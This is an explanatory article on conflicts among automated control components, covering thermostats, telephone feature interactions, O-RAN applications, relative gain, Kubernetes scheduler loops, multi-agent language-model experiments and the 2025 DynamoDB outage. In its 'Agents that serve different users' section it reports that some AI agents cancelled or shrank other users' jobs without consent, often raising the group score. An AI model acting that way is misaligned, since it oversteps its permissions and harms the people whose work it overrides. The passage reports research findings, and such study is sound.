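# Supervising Interactions Among Automated Control Components in Pipelines

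## Automated control components and how they are joined

Most large technical systems run under several automated controllers at once. In an office building, one program may switch the heating, another open the windows and a third cut energy use when the rooms are empty. Cars, mobile networks, power grids, cloud computing services and teams of AI agents that hand tasks to one another work in much the same way. Each controller can work as its designers intended while the combination fails. For example, the heating may run while the windows are open, or the front door of an empty flat may unlock itself. Supervising such a system means finding these failures, preventing them where possible and dealing with the rest.

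A control component is software that reads some state and issues commands that change a system, without a person deciding each time. A pipeline is a set of control components joined so that one's output or effect becomes another's input. The term covers stages in a row and also components that work side by side on the same equipment, since each reads a state that the others have altered.

### The control loop

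A control component repeats a loop: it reads the state, decides on a command, acts, and reads again. The plainest example is a thermostat. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and ventilation control, write out its rule. Let T be the room temperature, T_set the target and δ a margin that keeps the heater from switching too often. Then:

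- if T ≤ T_set − δ, the heater goes on;
- if T ≥ T_set, the heater goes off;
- anywhere in between, the heater stays as it was.

With a target of 21 °C and a margin of 1 °C, the heater starts at 20 °C and stops at 21 °C. The room keeps warming for a while because the radiators still hold hot water.

Each new reading reflects both the component's own last command and everything else that has happened in the room. The same reading of 20 °C could result from a cold night or an open window. Two components in the same room can therefore affect each other without exchanging a message.

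### Rule-based and learned components

A thermostat is a rule-based component, meaning that a person wrote its behaviour as explicit conditions and actions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) describes a controller for a whole home whose rules are nearly as short as a thermostat's. While people are at home, it raises the heating target when a room falls more than 0.5 °C below the comfort band, and lowers the cooling target when a room goes more than 0.5 °C above it. When the home is empty, it sets the targets to 18 °C for heating and 27 °C for cooling. An engineer can read these rules and work out what the controller will do at any temperature, including one that has never occurred.

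A learned component gets its behaviour from data or rewards. It may be a classifier, a trained policy or an agent built on a language model. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel air conditioning trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program so that its behaviour scores higher. Every five minutes the controller reads 21 inputs, such as temperatures, humidity and weather, and computes how far to open a chilled-water valve. Its behaviour is encoded in numerical weights, which do not translate into conditions and actions.

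An engineer can read the scoring formula, but it does not reliably show how the controller will behave. Ali and colleagues left out any bonus for using less energy than the target, because such a bonus would reward the controller for keeping a valve closed even as comfort collapsed. On fan-coil units, which the training had not covered, the controller's output jumped between extremes. The controller has run only in shadow mode, where the system logs commands without carrying them out, so it has not affected hotel guests.

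Operators accept this because learned components can save money or handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% from live trials at two sites in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that AI agents can handle even more varied situations, but are often less reliable and harder to interpret. Learned components make a combination harder to predict, though a combination can also fail when every component is a short, readable rule.

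### Four ways of joining components

Suppose a room has three controllers. The heating controller is the thermostat above. The window controller opens a motorised window at 21.5 °C and closes it at 19.5 °C. The energy-saving controller lowers the heating target to 18 °C when the room is empty.

The heating and window controllers both affect the temperature of the same room. The heater stops at 21 °C, but the radiators are still hot and warm the room to 21.5 °C, and the window opens. Cold air brings the room down to 20 °C, and the heater starts again while the window is still open. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026) use a loop of this kind as an example in *SHACR*, a study of clashing rules in smart homes, and point out that neither rule is incorrect.

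An interaction occurs when one component's presence changes what another does or achieves. It is a conflict if it stops a component or the whole system from meeting its requirement, as happens here if the building has to save energy. Conflicts can be direct, indirect or implicit, depending on how the components' effects meet. The endless cycle of heating and airing is also an emergent behaviour, one that the whole pipeline shows but no component shows when it runs alone.

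The same problem occurs in larger plants. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe radiators on a shared water circuit, where one valve changes the pressure at the others when it moves. Those valves then move too, and the circuit may never settle. They also cite cleanroom guidance against controlling both the central air handler and the individual zones by airflow, because the two loops "may fight for control".

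In a layered arrangement, one component sets the target that another works towards. The energy-saving controller does this when it changes the thermostat's target from 21 °C to 18 °C and leaves the switching to the thermostat. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a home trial in which the experimental controllers likewise sent a temperature setpoint to the heat pump maker's own controller. The advantage of layering is that only one component commands the equipment. If the energy-saving controller switched the heater off directly, it would command "off" in a cold, empty room while the thermostat commanded "on". Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, use "conflict" only for this narrower case, in which a system cannot carry out all the commands at once. Their example is a car whose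 cruise control calls for more acceleration while its speed-limit control calls for less.

Components in series each pass their output to the next. For example, a classifier might use motion-sensor data to determine whether the room is empty and pass the result to the energy-saving controller. If someone sits still for an hour and the classifier's output changes to "empty", the controller lowers the target to 18 °C and the thermostat lets the room cool. Both later components have worked as designed, but on a false input. Language-model agents can have similar problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) catalogues faults that include failed hand-offs of a task between agents and settings that do not reach the next component.

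Finally, one component can check another. Ali and colleagues placed a layer of fixed, non-learned limits between their learned controller and the valves. One of these limits allows a valve to move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. In its discussion of the DeepMind trials, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes limits on actions, which a designer can guarantee by construction, from limits on future sensor readings, which can only be predicted. A checker can therefore guarantee that the valve never jumps, but not that the room will stay below 24 °C, because the temperature also depends on the weather and on whether someone opens the door.

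### The feature-interaction problem in telephone networks

Telephone engineers named this kind of failure "feature interaction." Computer-controlled exchanges, which arrived in the 1960s, made it possible to add features to the basic telephone call (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). Features such as call forwarding and call waiting are control components because each reads the state of a call and changes what the exchange does next.

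Accounts differ on when people recognized the feature interaction problem. *About Feature Interaction*, a guide to Zave's research, puts it in the early 1980s, while Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, puts it at the end of that decade. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, traces the name "feature interaction problem" to a 1989 conference paper by Bowen and colleagues. A series of research workshops began in 1992.

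One classic clash involves two features. Originating call screening blocks outgoing calls to numbers on a list. Call forwarding on busy sends a call on to another number when the line is engaged. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, take three users. A has put C on the screening list, and B forwards calls to C. Now A dials B:

1. Screening compares the dialled number with the list. B is not on it, so the call proceeds.
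2. B's line is busy, and forwarding redirects the call to C.
3. A is through to C, the very connection that screening was there to prevent.

If the exchange refuses step 2 instead, B's forwarding fails. No outcome satisfies both subscribers. Bredereke describes how a teenager could exploit the gap by setting the forbidden number as the forwarding target on the family telephone and then calling home.

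Reversing the order does not help. Bredereke imagines a user who has blocked all outgoing long-distance calls and then forwards incoming calls to a friend's house in a neighbouring town. If forwarding runs first, screening treats each forwarded call as an outgoing long-distance call and blocks it. Bredereke attributes the problem to screening's assumption that the caller reaches the number dialled. Forwarding makes that assumption false without any change to screening itself.

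Atlee (2011), in *Feature Interactions*, states the general pattern in logical notation. Write F₁ and F₂ for two features, Φ₁ and Φ₂ for their requirements, ⊨ for "satisfies" and ⊕ for combination. A harmful interaction exists when

F₁ ⊨ Φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ Φ₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂.

Each feature meets its requirement on its own, but the two together do not meet both requirements, so testing them one at a time cannot reveal the fault.

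Many interactions are harmless, and some are intended, such as a child lock interfering with a car's power windows. Zave complains that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad, and gives a case in which the same behaviour is right or wrong depending on the people involved. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call for Alice should be forwarded from Bob to Carol. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should stop at Bob's telephone, where Alice can answer it. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, so inspecting the software could not show which outcome is correct.

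### Why checking case by case runs out

Telephone companies at first handled feature interactions by hand. Reiff-Marganiec explains that one company usually wrote both the exchange software and its features, the features were few, and experienced designers knew the code. A Bell Labs abstract, *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), describes working out how each new feature should behave with every existing one. The resulting rules could be intricate. For instance, automatic callback could not start if the busy party had call waiting, unless another caller was already waiting.

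Then the number of features grew, and deregulation brought in suppliers who did not share their code with one another. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined the 28 pairs formed by eight common features. Twenty of those pairs had specified interactions, 37 in all. In 2011 Atlee cited more than 1,000 features in a single telephone system. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and at an hour per pair, one engineer would need about 250 working years to examine them all.

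A set of n components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. Each component is either in a combination or not, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities, from which we subtract the empty set and the n single components.

| Components | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 247 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Adding an eleventh component raises the number of pairs from 45 to 55 and the number of combinations of two or more components from 1,013 to 2,036. These counts leave out order and timing, and the screening example needed a separate check for each order.

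Larger combinations matter because some failures do not show up in any pair. Marghalani and colleagues describe an example with three rules. The first runs a robot vacuum in a flat every day. The second sets a "someone is here" flag when the hallway sensor detects motion, and the third unlocks the front door in the daytime when that flag is set. When the vacuum passes through the hallway of the empty flat, it sets off the sensor and the front door unlocks. The vacuum cannot unlock the door if any one of the rules is removed, so checking the rules in pairs does not reveal the problem with the lock.

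It is less clear how common such cases are. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five optional parts of a language-model agent, including planning instructions, memory and tool use. In every setting, some smaller set did at least as well as all five. On a question-answering benchmark, a small open model scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five parts, though the gap nearly disappeared with the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

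Yet a formula that gave each part one fixed effect accounted for about 92% of the variation in the small model's scores on that benchmark, and adding terms for pairs of parts made its predictions worse. Liu found one three-way effect and calls it exploratory. These results are some evidence that the effects of most combinations can be predicted from their individual parts. They are weak evidence about safety, because a rare combination that permits an unsafe action would barely change an average score.

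Zave lists four tasks in managing interactions: detecting possible interactions, distinguishing good ones from bad, preventing the bad ones and enabling the good ones. Supervising a pipeline also requires someone to limit what each component may do, decide which command prevails when commands conflict, check the combination of components before it runs, and monitor it once it is running, with the means to intervene. The records must also be good enough to establish what happened and who is responsible.

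## Conflicts over shared settings and shared goals

Mobile network engineers have a well-developed vocabulary for conflicts like the one between the heating and the motorised window, because several automatic functions have tuned the same radio equipment since 4G.

### How O-RAN divides control

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. It consists of the antennas, the base stations and their software. A handful of suppliers used to provide nearly all of it. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, publishes specifications for an open version called O-RAN, which splits the base station into separate units and lets an operator combine equipment and software from competing suppliers.

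Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, a survey of 106 papers, describe three tiers of control applications:

| Application | Where it runs | Speed of its control loop | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time controller | Slower than 1 second | Policies, training of models |
| xApp | Near-real-time controller | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Handovers, load balancing, energy saving |
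| dApp | The base station's own units | Below a millisecond | Sharing out radio capacity from moment to moment |

Each application reads performance measures, such as the share of dropped calls, and changes settings, such as transmit power or antenna tilt. The rApps send policies to the tier below, and the xApps send commands to the base station. Conflicts can arise within a tier or between tiers. For example, an xApp can reverse the effect of an rApp's policy before the rApp's next update.

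### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In a direct conflict, two components set the same parameter to different values. Suppose an energy-saving application lowers a cell's transmit power at night, while a coverage application raises it to reach phones at the edge of the cell. The cell can have only one power level, so the later command replaces the earlier one.

The standard example in the research literature concerns handovers, in which a moving phone passes from one cell to the next. The network adds a bias, called the cell individual offset, to a cell's measured signal strength when it compares cells. The survey by Wadud and colleagues describes two functions that both change this offset:

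1. The load-balancing function lowers the offset of a crowded cell, so that phones move to its neighbours.
2. The handover function detects that phones are leaving too early and raises the offset again.
3. The load-balancing function receives no notice of this. Its next reading still shows a crowded cell, so it lowers the offset once more.

Neither function reaches its target, and the cycle continues until someone intervenes.

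Two components can share a setting without conflict. The survey cites simulations of applications that act only when a measure leaves an acceptable range, as a thermostat does. Two such applications can control the same setting if at least one value of that setting keeps both measures within range.

An indirect conflict occurs when applications change different settings that affect the same measure. A coverage application may change an antenna's tilt while a handover application changes the offset. Both changes move the boundary where phones switch cells. If both applications act at once, the boundary becomes unstable and more handovers fail. A check for two applications writing to the same setting would miss this conflict. Engineers who know about the link can record tilt and offset as a group and check changes to either against the other.

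An implicit conflict arises through a link that nobody had recorded. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives an example with energy saving and load balancing. The load-balancing application moves phones out of a crowded cell into the neighbouring cells while the energy-saving application reduces transmit power in those neighbours. The phones arrive in cells with a weak signal, and more handovers fail. The load-balancing application has no data on the power change, so its own readings cannot explain the failures.

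Writers draw the line between indirect and implicit conflicts in different places. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a conflict implicit when one application's setting changes a second setting, which in turn affects another application's measure. Its example is a change in a cell's bandwidth, which alters how many blocks of radio capacity another application can share out. The survey's scheme would class the same case as indirect if engineers had already modelled that link. Under that scheme, an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once somebody has traced its cause and added it to the operator's records.

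Wadud and colleagues cite a sandbox study in which two harmless applications, one maximising throughput and the other saving energy, halved throughput when their decisions began to oscillate. How often this happens in working networks is unknown. Most xApps are closed source, and operators have good reason to forbid experiments that might disrupt calls, so Wadud and colleagues rely on synthetic data and simulation. The survey also found little end-to-end testing of implicit conflicts.

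### What changed with learned functions

The first automatic tuning functions, in 4G networks, followed written rules. A single supplier usually wrote all of the rules, so it could list which settings each function changed and work out the interactions in advance. Conflicts still occurred, and the one over the cell offset appears in a 2014 study of these functions.

According to the survey, learning made conflicts harder to manage in two ways. A learned function's link between settings and measures comes from training, so engineers cannot list its conflicts at design time. Functions trained separately may also each learn a policy that is sensible on its own but works badly with the others. Some evidence for this comes from simulations in which two applications, one allocating transmit power and the other radio capacity, performed better when trained together.

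O-RAN then allowed competing vendors to supply applications. Sharma and colleagues doubt that these vendors would cooperate on joint training, and each vendor can keep its application's inner workings secret. An operator may therefore have to manage a conflict between two applications without being able to read their rules or retrain them.

### Measuring how strongly two loops interact

Process engineers faced the same problem in chemical plants, where one valve may affect both a temperature and a pressure. In 1966 the engineer Bristol proposed the relative gain, a number for comparing a controller's effect on the variable it controls with and without the other controller running.

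Suppose two adjoining rooms each have a heater and a controller. Let u₁ and u₂ be changes in the heater settings, and y₁ and y₂ the resulting changes in the room temperatures once everything has settled. Near the usual settings, the effects roughly add up:

y₁ = K₁₁u₁ + K₁₂u₂
y₂ = K₂₁u₁ + K₂₂u₂

One step of heater 1 warms room 1 by K₁₁ degrees and, through the wall, warms room 2 by K₂₁ degrees. *Module 6*, a set of teaching notes on multivariable systems, gives the derivation in this notation, comparing two situations.

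If heater 2 stays fixed, one step of heater 1 warms room 1 by K₁₁. If controller 2 is running and holds room 2 exactly at its target, then y₂ = 0. The second equation gives u₂ = −(K₂₁/K₂₂)u₁, and substituting this into the first gives

y₁ = (K₁₁ − K₁₂K₂₁/K₂₂)u₁.

The relative gain λ is the first effect divided by the second:

λ = 1 / (1 − K₁₂K₂₁/(K₁₁K₂₂)).

A value of 1 means switching on controller 2 does not change the effect of heater 1. The table uses K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 2 and three values for the cross-gains, with K₁₂ = K₂₁ in each row.

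| Cross-gains | λ | Change in room 1 per step, heater 2 fixed | Change in room 1 per step, controller 2 running |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.33 | +2 °C | +1.5 °C |
| 1.8 | 5.3 | +2 °C | +0.38 °C |
| 3 | −0.8 | +2 °C | −2.5 °C |

In the first row, one step of heater 1 warms room 1 by 2 °C and room 2 by 1 °C. Controller 2 turns heater 2 down by half a step to remove the extra degree from room 2, which also cools room 1 by half a degree. An engineer who tuned controller 1 with heater 2 fixed would find it slightly slow once controller 2 was also running.

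In the second row, the two controllers mostly cancel each other out. To warm room 1 by 2 °C, heater 1 has to rise by 5.3 steps while heater 2 falls by 4.7. If heater 1's controller is tuned alone, it becomes very sluggish when both controllers run. The engineer could make it act about five times as strongly, but it would then overreact whenever heater 2 was switched off or at its limit.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, treat values of about 5 to 10 or more as a sign that a system is hard to control under any design, because small model errors matter so much. Here, if K₁₁ fell by 19%, from 2 to 1.62, both heaters would warm the two rooms in the same proportion, so no combination of settings could warm one room without changing the temperature of the other.

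In the third row, each heater warms the neighbouring room more than its own, as if the thermostats had been swapped. One step of heater 1 adds 2 °C to room 1 and 3 °C to room 2. Controller 2 cancels the 3 °C by turning its heater down 1.5 steps, which cools room 1 by 4.5 °C. Room 1 ends up 2.5 °C colder than it started, so controller 1 turns its heater up again and makes the room colder still.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite give a theorem for controllers that keep adjusting until the error is gone. If a loop has a negative relative gain, at least one of three things must be true: the whole system is unstable, that loop is unstable by itself, or the system becomes unstable when that loop is switched off. If both room controllers are stable alone, the whole system must be unstable. The remedy in this case is to swap the connections so that each controller commands the heater with the larger effect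 on its room, which makes the relative gain 1.8.

The failure may appear only when someone adjusts the other controller. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on coupled control loops, analyzes a system with λ = −1 in which the second controller has an adjustable strength k. The steady effect of the first controller's command on its own measure is (1 − k)/(1 + k). This is 1 when the second controller is off, zero when k = 1 and negative when k is larger. The first controller could therefore work well for months and then fail because another team strengthened the second, even if the first controller's code had not changed.

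In *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks* (2013), Tall, Combes and colleagues apply similar mathematics to mobile networks. In their model, each function changes its setting at a rate proportional to the gap between a measure and its target. Functions that are each stable alone can be unstable together, depending on the eigenvalues of the matrix of gains, which give the rates at which different patterns of error grow or shrink.

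In the two-room example, the problem arises when one room is too warm and the other is too cold. A single controller removes an error at a rate of 2, but this error shrinks at a rate of 2 minus the cross-gain. With cross-gains of 1, the rate is 1. With cross-gains of 1.8, the rate is 0.2, so the correction takes ten times as long as it would with a single controller. With cross-gains of 3, the rate is −1 and the error grows.

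### Why relative gain holds only near one operating point

The K values are slopes measured around one state of the system. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a soft-drink plant that mixes sugar and water. One controller uses the sugar flow to regulate the total amount, and another uses the water flow to regulate the sugar fraction. The relative gain of this arrangement equals the sugar fraction. At 20% sugar it is 0.2, so the arrangement is poor, but at 80% it would be 0.8 and the arrangement would be reasonable.

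In a mobile network, the slopes change with the traffic over the day. Tall and colleagues therefore suggest estimating them separately for each set of conditions, for instance each hour. A value of λ measured at night may not apply to the evening peak.

The relative gain λ also depends on how fast the changes are. In a pressurised vessel that Skogestad and Postlethwaite analyse, it is 1 for very slow and very fast changes but only about 0.25 in between. If the controllers act at that intermediate speed, a test of the settled system would miss the problem. The formula also gives λ = 1 whenever either cross-gain is zero. One controller may then disturb the other heavily without being disturbed in return.

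Separating controllers by speed can reduce the coupling. Skogestad and Postlethwaite recommend that a slower layer take at least five times as long to respond as the layer below it. O-RAN's tiers partly separate controllers by speed, but the rApp and xApp time ranges meet at one second, so the tiers do not guarantee a fivefold gap. Two xApps in the same tier may respond at the same speed.

Many controllers do not need such treatment. *Interaction* notes that in a plant with thousands of loops, engineers can often handle each loop separately because most interactions are negligible.

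### An endless loop in Kubernetes

Relative gain suits settings that vary smoothly. Controllers that start, stop and move programs can also work against each other, but tracing their actions step by step is more useful for understanding those conflicts. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs on a cluster of machines, has many such controllers, each running a control loop with its own target. They share information about the cluster but have no common definition of the state it should reach.

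Liu, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Kivi*, a paper on a tool for verifying such clusters, collected 16 failures from user reports, conference talks and documentation. One of them involves three controllers:

- The deployment controller keeps the required number of copies of a program in existence.
- The scheduler chooses a machine for each new copy and does not move it afterwards.
- The descheduler evicts copies whose placement breaks its rules.

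The cluster had five machines of two classes, "on-demand" and "spot", and ran ten copies of a program. The scheduler was set to spread the copies evenly across the machines and across the two classes, with a difference of at most one in each case, and to favor on-demand machines.

The rules to spread copies evenly across machines and evenly across machine classes cannot both hold when ten copies run on two on-demand machines and three spot machines. If each machine gets two copies, the on-demand class has four and the spot class has six. Putting five copies in each class instead leaves one on-demand machine with three copies and one spot machine with one.

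The scheduler treated the rules as preferences, so it placed all ten copies anyway. The descheduler, however, enforced them strictly. If six copies are on on-demand machines and four on spot machines, the loop runs like this:

1. The descheduler finds a difference of two between the classes, where the rule allows one. It evicts a copy from an on-demand machine.
2. The deployment controller finds nine copies where there should be ten, and creates another.
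3. The scheduler compares the machines. The preference for on-demand machines tips the balance, and the new copy goes back to where the old one was.
4. The descheduler again finds six and four, and evicts a copy.

Every cycle stops a running program and starts it again. In O-RAN's terms, this is an indirect conflict because the descheduler decides which copies to remove, the scheduler decides where new ones go, and both decisions affect how evenly the copies are spread.

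Making the scheduler as strict as the descheduler would stop the loop but cause another fault. Liu and colleagues describe a second case, in which a three-machine cluster had two strict spreading rules and the sixth copy never started because no machine satisfied both. The underlying problem is that the operators' requirements contradict each other, so someone has to decide which matters more.

Four of the eight cases that Liu and colleagues examine most closely involve this kind of oscillation. They caution that their collection is too small to give reliable frequencies.

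### Agents that serve different users

Language-model agents can get in one another's way when each acts for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models in each. In every scenario, the users' requests compete for something limited:

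- In the computing setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running jobs.
- In the clinic, urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full.
- In the personal-assistant setting, 4 to 16 people share a food order, a reservation or a trip booking.
- In the software setting, four developers need their changes tested and merged before a release deadline.

The single agent, called the coordinator, received all the requests. In a team, each user had a separate agent. All teams except the "silent" ones could exchange messages. By default, each arrangement ran 20 times per scenario.

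In one computing scenario, the conflict arises when four researchers have 92 jobs waiting, which need 288 million tokens (units of model output) from a budget of 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. At the planned rates, they would together use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, but the work needs about fifteen. If no agent intervenes, nearly all of the budget goes to unfinished work.

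The researchers' four messages contain enough information for a better plan. One researcher writes that her results will decide whether a product launches, another that his jobs are routine and he can drop as many as necessary, and a third that Friday would be fine. An agent with all four messages can see what to cut, but each team agent starts with only its own user's request.

The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The table gives results for two Claude models, averaged over the scenarios. The computing and software scores are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

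| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

Silent teams almost completely failed in the computing setting, scoring 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the personal-assistant setting, the coordinator honoured a specific request from one user about twice as often as the teams with messages did.

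Agents in larger computing teams were less likely to act. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, and the share for GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82% to 25%. This is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for the shared budget, although the larger teams also had different scenarios.

Some agents interfered with other users' jobs, which the system allowed any agent to cancel. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

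Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Cancelling a low-value job frees budget for a better one, even if the cancelled job's owner never agreed. A supervisor who looked only at the group's total score would therefore miss the harm to individual users.

Adding a team leader, an agent with no jobs of its own, raised the computing scores at every team size. Leaders told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. Some of the gain may come from the leaders' clearer goal, since every leader was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone." In the software setting, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a leader as with one, which supports this explanation.

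Better communication did not always solve the problem either. In the clinic, teams without messaging matched or beat teams with it for four of the five models, probably because all the agents could read and write shared patient notes. In scenarios where the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book.

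Explicit instructions helped there. The agents were told not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the Opus 5 team's score rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The disadvantage of separate agents therefore depends heavily on their instructions for the shared task.

In the personal-assistant setting, the problem was often timing. Agents could place an order or booking while messages from other agents were still waiting to be read. Among team runs that ended in an order or booking, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order or booking in 94–99% of runs, but it had reached that agent's working context in only 47–67%.

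Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. With Opus 5, the request was honoured in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Restricting checkout to a team leader made almost no difference.

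## Stale checks, lost information and cascades

The personal-assistant agents in *Worse Together* placed orders before reading their messages, a timing fault that could have happened even if all the users had wanted the same thing. Three events that investigators have described in detail show how components can fail together without opposing goals. In an Amazon outage in October 2025, a program acted on an out-of-date check. In a fatal 2018 crash, an Uber test car's software kept discarding what it had recorded about a pedestrian's movements. In the April 2025 blackout of Spain and Portugal, each power plant that disconnected to protect its equipment raised the voltage at the plants still running.

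### How an old plan erased DynamoDB's address

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Many other AWS services depend on it. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. DNS returns the addresses of load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests across many servers. Load balancers fail and new ones come into use all the time, so software keeps the list of addresses up to date.

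AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of component that share this work:

- The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers that each of the service's names should point to and how much traffic each should get.
- The Enactors apply the plans. There are three, in separate groups of data centres, and they work independently so that the others can carry on if one fails.

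An Enactor picks up the latest plan and checks once that this plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the names one by one, waiting and trying again if another Enactor is updating the same name. Each update is a transaction that happens completely or not at all, so a name never ends up with a mixture of two plans. When the Enactor finishes, it deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

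On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. Call it A, call the fast one B, and suppose for illustration that their plans had the numbers 100 and 140:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts work. It meets long delays at several names.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes many more plans, up to number 140.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every name.
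4. B starts its clean-up. At the same time, A reaches the main name for the northern Virginia region and writes plan 100 over plan 140.
5. B's clean-up finds that plan 100 is many generations older than plan 140 and deletes it. All the addresses under the region's main name disappear with it.

This happened at 11:48 pm Pacific time. From then on, no program could open a new connection to DynamoDB in the region through that name.

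A's check was correct when A made it, because plan 100 was newer than the plan then in force. By step 4 this was no longer true, and A did not check again. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The transaction did not prevent this, because it guaranteed that each name would receive one complete plan but not that the plan would be the latest.

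B's clean-up also treated a plan's age as a sign that it was safe to delete. That was usually correct, because very old plans are normally out of use, but A's late write had put one into use. If A had compared the plans' ages in the same transaction as the write, step 4 would have failed harmlessly. If B had checked whether any name was using plan 100, the region would have kept an outdated list of load balancers, which would probably have been much better than an empty one.

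AWS had split the system into parts and run three Enactors for reliability, but the race was possible only because one Enactor could overtake another. Deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the Enactors could apply a new plan, so engineers had to correct it by hand. AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. Researchers have since reproduced the race in formal models.

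### How the outage spread to servers and health checks

Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records at 2:25 am. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40 am, as old directory entries stored on their machines expired. But the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, because other components had reacted to the missing database.

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | Event |
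|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's regional name loses its addresses, and server leases begin to lapse |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the addresses, and the lease manager becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new requests and start restarting the lease manager's machines |
| 5:28 am | All the leases are back, but a backlog of network settings has built up |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects failing health checks at load balancers |
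| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | The server-rental service works normally |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

The first of these components manages the physical machines behind EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. It holds a lease on each machine, which is a temporary record that the component is in charge of that machine. To keep a lease active, it has to complete a check every few minutes. The checks use the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but a machine without a lease could not accept new ones.

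When the database returned, the manager tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. Suppose it can process 100 requests a minute and a request expires after 10 minutes. If more than 1,000 requests are waiting, a new one will expire before its turn comes. A retry then joins the back of the queue, and the manager can keep working indefinitely while completing very few renewals. AWS does not give the actual rates, but it reports this pattern, which it calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established recovery procedure. They limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues and gave the manager time to complete each request.

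New virtual servers could start again at 5:28 am, but they needed network settings before they could communicate. The component that distributes these settings had a backlog, and by 6:21 am it was running late. Another component put the new servers into service behind load balancers before their settings had arrived. Health checks on them alternated between failing and passing. The load balancer's automation removed the server or load-balancer node from DNS after each failure and restored it after each success.

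This switching added to the load on the health-check system and slowed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of load-balancer capacity out of service, including some healthy equipment. Engineers ended this part of the incident by turning the failover off.

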